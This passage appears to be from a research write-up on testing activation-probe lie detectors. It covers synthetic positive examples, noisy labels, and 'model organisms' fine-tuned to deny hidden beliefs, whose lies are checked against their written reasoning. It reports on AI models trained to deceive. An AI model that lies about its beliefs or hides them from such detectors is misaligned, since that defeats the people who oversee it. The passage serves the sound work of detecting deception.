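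Generated positives are a weak substitute for real ones in a test set. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim used a language model to write more spam messages based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped training, but increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, and some of the generated messages were very similar. A hundred such messages might contain little more information than the few real ones used to generate them.

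Holding out some of the few positives for testing also leaves fewer for training. In their main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim held out none for choosing the probes' settings, reasoning that someone with only a handful couldn't spare any. A builder in that position may have to leave the AUROC forecast unchecked until more positives turn up.

### Labels that may be wrong

A probe can also appear to fail because the labels are wrong. This is a particular problem for lie detection, where the label depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Researchers often test lie detectors on "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to show a particular bad behaviour. A model trained to deny having a secret might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the denial, or have learned to produce it automatically.

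Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. For three families, the developers had checked only how the models behaved. The strongest evidence was for a set of models trained to assume the user is a particular gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. Even in this set, the version trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time when Cooney and colleagues gave it new questions.

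If a model labeled as lying isn't lying, a lie detector is right not to flag it, but the test counts this as a miss. A forecast that the detector would fail would then seem correct only because the label is wrong.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models of their own that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, compared with 0.91 on lies the same base models told when prompted. So invalid labels don't explain all the poor results on trained models. Training may not be the cause either, because the probe's AUROC was only 0.68 when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender secret.

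Ordinary labelling errors also matter. One test set labels a reply as a lie when the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly in neutral settings but wrongly when the question is framed as harmful. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers that the set treats as correct for Llama-3.3-70B. The results conflicted with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all of those labels were wrong and the errors were unrelated to the probe's scores, then by the correction formula for noisy labels, they would multiply every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 0.34 − 0.13 = 0.53. A perfect probe would then score about 0.77. The checking model also makes mistakes, so the real effect could be smaller.

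Some of these errors are avoidable. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the model knew the right answer. For honesty, they used a benchmark in which the model is first asked a neutral question and then put under pressure, so a correct answer followed by a wrong one is at least evidence of knowledge. A forecaster can filter examples this way before step 5 of the protocol, then score the forecast both on all the labels and on only those with evidence of belief. If the two scores disagree, the test hasn't settled whether the forecast was right.

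Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so any filtering protocol keeps only lies that some method could already expose. On their own models, a language model that reads the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. An AUROC measured on verified lies may therefore overstate performance on lies that leave no such trace.
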